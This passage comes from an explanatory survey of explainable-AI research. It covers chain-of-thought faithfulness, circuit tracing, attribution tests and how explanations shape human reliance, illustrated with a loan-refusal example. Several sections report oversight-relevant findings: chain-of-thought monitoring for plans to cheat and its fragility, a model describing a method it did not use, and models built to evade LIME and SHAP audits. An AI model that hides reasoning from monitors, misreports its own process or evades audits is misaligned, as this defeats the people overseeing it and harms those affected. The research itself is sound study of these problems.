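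How much models rely on their written reasoning also varies by model and by task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing part of the reasoning changed the answer. For three models, including a version of Claude Opus, the answer changed in 28% to 35% of cases when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praises the story and condemns the acting. For a fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, the rate was at least 66% on every task. That model also got no answers right when it had to reply without writing any reasoning first.

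Credit files often contain conflicting evidence, such as a good income and a missed payment. Reading the chain of thought may therefore be more useful for them than for most cases, although removing a step made a difference only about 30% of the time.

### Looking inside the model

Tests like these infer the causes of an answer from changes in what the model writes. Researchers can also study the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used a method called circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model, traced which internal features affected which others, and checked the result by altering features in the original model.

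The model used two methods at once. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The model did not add 36 and 59 by the school method it described, although that method is correct and most readers would accept it without question. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions but didn't require the two to match. Researchers found the mismatch by reading the model's internal representations, which also showed how it had added the numbers. A hint test would not have found it, because nobody had added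 a misleading cue.

A lender couldn't yet use this method to explain our applicant's refusal. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that specialists needed hours to analyse even short prompts. The approximation also leaves out some of what the original model does. The route to a sum is easy to recognise because a sum has two inputs and one right answer, but a loan file may run to thousands of words. A feature that responds to "missed payments" might also respond to lateness in general or to an anxious tone in the applicant's letter. Finding that such a feature was active doesn't establish how much it contributed to the refusal, or that nothing else would have led to the same result.

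### Poor explanations, useful evidence

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, is not explainability. They objected to researchers treating this text as a description of how the model reached its answer, because it can omit what influenced the answer, or contain a mistake that the model later corrects without the text showing the correction. They also noted that a language model does many calculations in parallel, which a sequence of sentences may be unable to represent. On this view, a chain of thought needs independent evidence before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

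Korbak and colleagues, also writing in 2025, were more interested in using the text to catch dangerous behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. They thought the text was worth monitoring, though imperfect, mainly because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper for long division. Those results then have to appear in the text in some form, even if other influences don't. MiniMax-M2.5 answered nothing correctly without its reasoning, which fits this argument.

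The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different uses. A company that monitors a million chains of thought benefits even if the text reveals misconduct only some of the time. Our applicant has one refusal and needs the reasons given for it to be right.

The argument from hard tasks also offers the applicant little help. A model could easily weigh an income, a debt ratio and two missed payments without writing anything down, so what it writes may not affect the result. For a harder task, such as counting the missed payments in two years of bank statements, the model might need to keep a running list, which the applicant could check for payments wrongly marked as missed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the text's effect on the result to the difficulty of the task.

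Korbak and colleagues warned that this source of evidence is fragile, because new training methods could make the text less informative or remove the model's need to write it. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, so a lender can't assume that a check that works on one model will work on its successor.

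## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of a large model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we knew which inputs mattered to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore change the inputs, the model or the training data, and check whether the explanation fits what happens. The hint test does this for language models. Researchers designed most of the tests below for feature attributions.

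### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Loan officers might decide on actual applications with the explanations in front of them, while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Volunteers with no lending experience might read an explanation and predict the model's decision.
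- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. A computer calculates a stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions.

Each level takes fewer resources than the one before it but gives less evidence about real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the third is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most work in computer science relies on the third level anyway, and that its link to human understanding is largely untested.

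The first two levels mainly measure whether an explanation is useful. A useful explanation can still be unfaithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example, so testing faithfulness depends heavily on the third level, even though it is far from real use.

### Deleting the inputs ranked highest

A deletion test removes inputs in order, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records how the output changes. If the ranking is right, the first few deletions should change the output most.

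Under the version of the loan formula with the extra 30-point rule, the refused applicant scores 380. The formula requires a number for every input, so "deleting" one means replacing it with the comparison applicant's value (an income of 50, a debt ratio of 20 or no missed payments). Because we are explaining a refusal, deleting inputs in the order a good explanation ranks them should raise the score quickly.

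| Order given by the explanation | After one deletion | After two | After three | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt ratio, income | 490 | 520 | 540 | 137 |
| Missed payments, income, debt ratio | 490 | 510 | 540 | 133 |
| Income, debt ratio, missed payments | 400 | 460 | 540 | 87 |

For both explanations that start with missed payments, one deletion turns the refusal into an approval, while the explanation that starts with income takes all three deletions. The test therefore identifies the worst explanation and, of the other two, rates the one that puts the debt ratio second slightly better.

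That preference depends on the replacement values. If we take them from the other approved applicant, whose debt ratio is 40, putting the debt ratio second gives an average rise of 97 and putting income second gives 113. As with the Shapley values, neither result is a mistake, but a lender could publish whichever comparison suited its explanation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the rankings of explanation methods on deletion tests are also highly sensitive to the replacement value.

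A pass shows that the inputs ranked highest do move the output when these particular values replace them, but it does not show that the sizes of the shares are right. An explanation that gave the missed payments −1,000 points would pass as easily as one that gave them −95, provided the order was the same. A method can also be designed to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one that optimises its ranking for deletion tests and for insertion tests, which restore inputs one at a time instead of removing them. Its rankings may well be good, but a high score on those same tests is not independent evidence of that.

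A more basic problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Because the selection was random, the fall was not evidence that those pixels were especially important. A deletion test on such inputs can therefore make a worthless explanation appear to identify what the model relies on.

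### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model after each round of deletions:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, for example, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

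The retrained model has learned that the constant colour that replaces deleted pixels carries no information, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the deletions removed real information. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, a retrained model was still 63.5% accurate.

The researchers checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the four informative inputs.

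On real photographs, integrated gradients and two other basic methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

However, retraining tests what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose our lender also records overdraft fees, which carry nearly the same information as missed payments. A model retrained without missed payments would use the fees and lose little accuracy, so an explanation that correctly named missed payments would score badly. An incorrect explanation can also score well. If job history predicts default, removing it will make a retrained model less accurate even though the loan formula never used it, and the letter citing "unstable employment" will look faithful. Hooker and colleagues advise masking inputs the original model is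 known to ignore, but for a black box the lender may not know which those are.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way for explanations to pass the RemOve-And-Retrain test. They altered finished explanations without using the model or the data, so the changes couldn't have added any information about the model. The scores often improved anyway, and Song et al. traced this to a bias in the test towards blurry explanations.

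### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map shows an attribution for an image by highlighting the important pixels. The researchers made a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, and made the map again. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be describing what the trained network learned.

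In a second version of the test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. They argued that if an explanation of medical scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it would not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Maps based on plain slopes passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes, produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomised. The sets of pixels that counted for and against the prediction changed almost immediately, but someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed this.

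If an explanation changes when the model's weights change, that shows only that it depends on the model. Software that reversed the sign of every input's share would pass this test, but its explanations would be wrong every time. An explanation can also change when the model hasn't. Martens and colleagues give an example in which approximate SHAP, run twice on the same credit decision with different random seeds, lists two different sets of important inputs.

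Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed.

### Planting a known cause

Those pictures are an example of a planted cause, where researchers arrange to know the right answer in advance. Before using SHAP on a black box, our lender could test it the same way on its own formula, where anyone can work out the correct shares. The *XAI-Units* (2025) benchmark checks attribution methods with unit tests, which in software are small tests with known answers. According to the paper, without such answers, most metrics give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors.

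A pass shows that the method found this cause in this model. If the researchers planted the cause in the training data, they also have to assume that the model learned to use it. Baer and colleagues warn that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it did. For example, a network might recognise the planted object by its shadow. A map highlighting the object would then pass, while a faithful map highlighting the shadow would fail.

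Writing the model by hand removes that doubt, but a handwritten model is usually much simpler than the one the lender wants to explain. Planted causes also tend to be conspicuous. A method that always highlighted the brightest part of a picture would find a bright watermark without examining the model.

### Predicting the model's output

If an explanation describes how a model works, people who have read it should be better at predicting what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this prediction task forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

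*ConSim* (2025) sets out the forward test in three phases. Participants read a description of the task, study examples of the model's predictions with explanations, and then predict its output on new cases. The score is the share of their predictions that match the model's output, even where the model is wrong. A control group does the same without explanations.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the outputs of models that used tabular data, and explanations based on typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation.

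Researchers now often replace the participants with language models to save money, as *ConSim* does. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language models could do well without good explanations. The original model had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model that had seen no explanations or examples scored above 70%, which means it made at least 40% of the original model's mistakes. It was probably solving the task itself and finding the same cases confusing.

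*ConSim* tries to prevent this by renaming the categories "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed what each label stood for, such as "surgeon". It outscored every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the original model recognised surgeons. An explanation of a loan decision could pass in the same way by hinting at the outcome, for instance through apologetic wording whenever the loan was refused.

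Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph had a highlighted region that was supposed to show what the AI had used. The researchers controlled how correct this explanation was by making the highlighting overlap with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The graphs were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

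People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. However, accuracy was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a small improvement in faithfulness may make no difference to users. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well. Some people who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that someone has understood the model.

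### Why ratings measure plausibility

Asking users whether an explanation is good is easier than testing whether it is true of the system. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that found questionnaires mainly asked about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. But people who rate an explanation normally can't see the model's calculation, so they can only compare the explanation with what they expected. Loan officers, for example, would probably give good ratings to "unstable employment" as a reason for refusing a loan, even if the model hadn't used it.

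Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment also rated their experience at the end. People who gave higher ratings were reliably better at predicting the AI in only one of the four groups, the one that saw fully correct explanations. This was an exploratory result from groups of about 50, so it needs repeating. But it suggests that ratings are least informative when explanations are partly wrong, which is when a lender would most need a warning. Hase and Bansal likewise found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped.

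### Whether the tests agree

Rankings of explanation methods can be fairly stable within one kind of test. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues reproduced the broad order of methods using different models and some different datasets. But rankings from different tests agree poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, reports earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method one metric ranked highest was often the one another ranked lowest. The review recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

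Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can happen even when every measurement is exact. They built a model with four inputs and an output of 20, and compared three attributions of that output. The first test checks whether the shares predict the effect of deleting each input separately. The second deletes the two inputs with the largest shares, and the third keeps only those two. The best result on each test is in bold.

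| Inputs ranked highest | Error in predicting single deletions | Fall when both are deleted | Fall when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Inputs 3 and 4 act as substitutes. Deleting just one of them lowers the output by only 1 or 2 points, but deleting both lowers it by 19. Whether they are important therefore depends on whether they are deleted separately or together.

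Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests check different claims, and that an explanation's purpose should determine which claim must be correct. They imagine a refusal letter with room for two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each input, so the letter lists the late payments and the credit checks. Yet correcting either the credit history or the figure for existing credit would remove all 4 points. If the figure for existing credit were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

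Ranking each input by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this letter, but it fails in other cases. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither fault would appear. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a general replacement for Shapley values. Our applicant may need to find an error in the file, so the effects of individual corrections still seem the better starting point, with a check for pairs of inputs where either one alone can trigger the same penalty.

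### Models built to look harmless

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to deceive the tester, but a lender can mislead an applicant just by choosing among true explanations. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a smaller loan would have led to approval. The bank leaves out that being a man would also have led to approval. The bank's counterfactual would still pass any test of whether it is true.

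*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can also build the deception into the model. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered cases, many of which don't look like real people, so a model can discriminate against real applicants but not in the artificial cases. The researchers built models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on re-arrest, violent crime and German loans. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important once the models had been disguised in this way.

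Testing LIME and SHAP beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem. Both could find a planted cause in an ordinary model and still miss the bias in a model built to hide it. A deletion test might miss it too, because it also relies on altered inputs.

An auditor therefore can't treat a clean LIME or SHAP report as evidence that a model is fair, especially if the lender had a reason to hide something. The disguised models still discriminated against real people, so comparing decisions on real applications from men and women would have exposed the model built on the German data. But a gap in approvals may have several causes, since groups can differ in income or debt. An auditor who can also inspect the model's code and training records has a better chance of finding the cause.

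## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

An explanation can describe a system accurately without improving the decisions of the person who reads it. A loan officer who sees reasons beside a score might use them to catch the model's mistakes, or might trust the score more and follow it even when it is wrong.

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who get advice with an explanation to people who get the same advice without one. Many studies instead compare the first group to people who get no advice, which mixes up the value of the advice with the value of the explanation. Suppose loan officers judge 70 of 100 applicants correctly by themselves, 76 with a model's advice, and 77 with the advice and an explanation. Comparing 77 with 70 would credit the explanation with seven more correct judgments, although six came from the advice.

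The model's own accuracy is another benchmark. If the model is right about 80 applicants in 100 and the officers using it are right about fewer, the lender would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone, although there may be legal or ethical reasons to have a person decide.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Researchers have often measured reliance by counting how often people's final answers match correct advice and depart from wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this gives the advice credit for answers people would have reached anyway. They ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They count only the cases where the advice contradicts the first answer, which gives two measures:

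Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low score on the first measure indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so neither score is of much use alone.

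Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate overall only if people with AI advice are more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. This standard is strict, and other researchers use different ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of appropriate reliance and no agreed way to measure it, which makes results hard to compare.

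### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose the lender gives its officers 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows, and asks them to predict who repaid. The officers and the model are both right about 60 borrowers and both wrong about 10. Only the model is right about 20, and only the officers are right about 10. The officers therefore get 70 right on their own, and the model gets 80 right.

The table shows how many correct predictions the officers make after seeing the model's advice, if they never change an answer that the model agrees with.

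| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Accepting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model right (20) | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the officers right (10) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Both wrong (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct predictions | 76 | 77 | 80 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The explanation corrected the officers' judgments of five borrowers but led them to misjudge four others, whom they would have judged correctly without it. A study that measured only accuracy would report a one-point improvement. If the model tends to misjudge one kind of borrower, those four will often be of that kind.

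The last column shows that officers could raise their score further by accepting every recommendation the model makes. A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad. If the explanation had raised the 10 corrections to 15 without changing the 6 right answers, the officers would have scored 81, more than the model. If they had always known when to follow the model, they would have scored 90.

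### Experiments that measure both kinds of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first without help and then with a model's advice. About half the participants also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

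Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance did not fall significantly, going from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the model more often, because that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. The experiment seems too small to support this conclusion, since with about 100 people in each group, the result is compatible with a fall in self-reliance of around 10 points.

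People who saw explanations ended up 56.3% accurate, compared with 53.9% for those who saw only the advice, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 points from people's initial answers in the group that saw explanations and fell slightly in the advice-only group. Neither group met the researchers' standard for appropriate reliance.

Other experiments are more like the invented loan example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that ranked the inputs with explanations that included similar examples. People who saw examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw only ranked inputs, but kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who got no explanation. Both effects could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%, so the study is better evidence of their direction than of their size.

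In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers gave people two versions of an AI's advice, each with and without an explanation in words. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one version and 3.8 for the other. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise appropriate reliance.

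### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight earlier studies of AI advice with explanations. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than people using its advice. In one study of fake reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. In another, on loan defaults, the AI's help closed about two-thirds of the gap between people's performance and the AI's. When an AI is that much better than its users, an explanation can improve their decisions just by persuading them to follow the AI's advice.

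Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which people could not improve their accuracy just by accepting the AI's answers. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The researchers first measured how accurate people were on these tasks, then chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or written reasons for the answers to the logic questions.

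On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI working alone. But those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the answer and the confidence figure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The same pattern had appeared in a pilot with three groups of 50 people, though it was weaker in the group whose display also highlighted words pointing to the opposite answer.

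The comparison group saw a confidence figure that already indicated which answers were doubtful, so the experiment showed only that explanations added nothing to that figure. People might still make better decisions with an explanation than with an answer alone.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared showing people an AI's prediction with an explanation to showing them the prediction alone, and found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. They tended to be more accurate when they saw the AI's predictions, and the AI's accuracy was the best predictor of their own. They could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve this ability.

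### Combining the experiments

A single experiment can miss a small effect, so researchers combine the results of several in a meta-analysis. They usually measure the effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how much individuals' scores vary. If the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy were 10 points, an effect of 0.5 would mean that the groups' average accuracy differed by 5 points.

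Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, participants chose between options, their answers were scored as right or wrong, and different groups received different kinds of support. The comparison of explained AI advice with no support covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with the same kind of AI advice without explanations covers 7,706.

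| Comparison | Effect of advice with explanations |
|---|---|
| Against no support | 0.52 |
| Against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 |
| – examples | 0.07 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 |

For our loan officers, the first two effects would be about 5 points and 1 point, so most of the improvement over no support would come from the advice.

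Even the estimate of 1 point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned participants to groups at random and whether they had dropped any afterwards. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the effect in the low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero. Leaving out only the four high-risk studies reduces the overall estimate from 0.09 to 0.07, which is not significant either.

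Haag found no significant differences between types of explanation. Feature attributions had a significant effect when analysed separately, but the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are too uncertain to say that attributions work better.

A small average effect could mean that explanations hardly change what people do, or that they change a great deal in both directions, as in the invented loans, where a 1-point gain would be an effect of 0.1. The average can't distinguish these possibilities, so experiments that report both kinds of reliance are more informative.

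The average also hides some clear successes and failures. Haag describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged how much fat a meal contained. Those who saw example meals were better at noticing the AI's errors and more accurate than those who saw only its advice. Of these experiments, the one by Bauer and colleagues is closest to a loan officer's job. People decided whether to invest in borrowers who might not repay. LIME attributions changed how much weight they gave to the facts about each borrower, and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than people without explanations. Such exceptions seem rare, though. When Haag removed five unusual results, the rest varied little more than chance would explain, and the average stayed at about 0.1.

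Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions with less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles and found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but no more than AI predictions alone did. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) used 14 papers and also estimated the added effect of explanations at 0.09, though it was not yet significant. Adding more studies has made the estimate more precise but not larger. The reviews share some studies, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

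### When a person and an AI do better together

A lender also needs to know whether a loan officer and a model together make better decisions than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size −0.23). Neither result differed significantly between experiments that used explanations and those that didn't. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because those experiments may also differ in other ways.

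What did make a difference was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One research team used the same design on different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

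Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. If so, a lender might gain more from officers who are good at judging loans than from better explanations. This is still a hypothesis, because no one experimentally varied how skilled people were at identifying birds.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

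This result is weak evidence that the explanations caused the gain. The baseline is people with no AI, so the gain may have come from better answers if the systems that explained their answers were also more accurate. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

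### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants read descriptions of the patients, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

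The clinicians saw two cases without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, such as overdiagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

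| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the ordinary model raised it, partly because clinicians who are right 73% of the time have more room to get worse than to improve. The explanations could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. But they recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased model, and that could have been chance. Unlike the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they did not make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

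### What the laboratory evidence leaves out

Few experiments use professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments, may care less about spotting a fake hotel review than a loan officer cares about avoiding a default. The type of participant made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, but in their 2026 analysis crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did.

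Most experiments last a single session. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants had two practice reviews and got no feedback on the other 16. A loan officer who uses the same model for a year sees some of its mistakes and might learn which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading them. We can't tell which from Haag's meta-analysis, because it measures accuracy during the task and excludes studies in which people got explanations only afterwards to help them learn.

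The tasks are narrow too. Haag included only classification tasks, and about 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues came from choices between fixed options. Loan officers can do more than approve or refuse. If an explanation shows that two missed payments decided our applicant's case, the officer can call the bank and find out that one of them was the bank's mistake. An experiment that only let participants approve or refuse would not measure that benefit.

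Experiments on explanations often use models that are old or artificially unreliable. The model that advised people about hotel reviews was a support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, and the researchers arranged for its advice to be wrong half the time. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI. Current language models can write longer explanations and answer questions about them, so an average over older experiments may not predict how these explanations affect users' decisions.

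A lender could run a more relevant trial with its own staff. It would give all its loan officers the same model's advice on past loans, show explanations to a random half of the officers, and report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. The lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved, so the trial could test whether explanations help officers spot bad loans, but not whether they help officers spot good applicants the lender wrongly refused.

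## Why users accept wrong advice and which designs help

In the invented trial of 100 loans, explanations led officers to give up four correct judgments that they would have kept if they had seen only the model's advice. Researchers have proposed several causes for this kind of over-reliance and tested ways to reduce it.

### Checking takes effort

An officer can accept the model's advice or spend time checking it. Suppose a full check of a loan file takes 20 minutes and always reveals whether the advice is wrong. The model in the trial was wrong about 20 borrowers in 100, so an officer who checked every file would find a mistake every 100 minutes on average. If the model were wrong about only 2 in 100, each mistake would take nearly 17 hours to find, and most officers would probably stop checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard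 Cachon on how organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems become more reliable.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI, while the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay. All three affected over-reliance. So people may accept wrong advice because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, not necessarily because they are gullible.

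*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Anyone can verify a route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. But nobody can verify a prediction that our applicant will default on a loan until the applicant has either defaulted or repaid it.

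The officer can still verify the facts behind the prediction. The officer can check "Missed payments in March and April on this account" with one call to the bank, but can check little except the arithmetic in "−95 for missed payments". If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should help loan officers catch wrong data more than wrong predictions, and experiments that use only correct data will miss most of the benefit.

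Making advice easier to check doesn't help if people read the explanation instead of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing an AI's advice on a nurses' shift plan. When given explanations, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The paper suggests that reading the explanation had replaced some of their own checking. Participants welcomed the explanations but didn't accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident, so the study provides weaker evidence about their decisions than about where they looked.

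### Fluent text persuades

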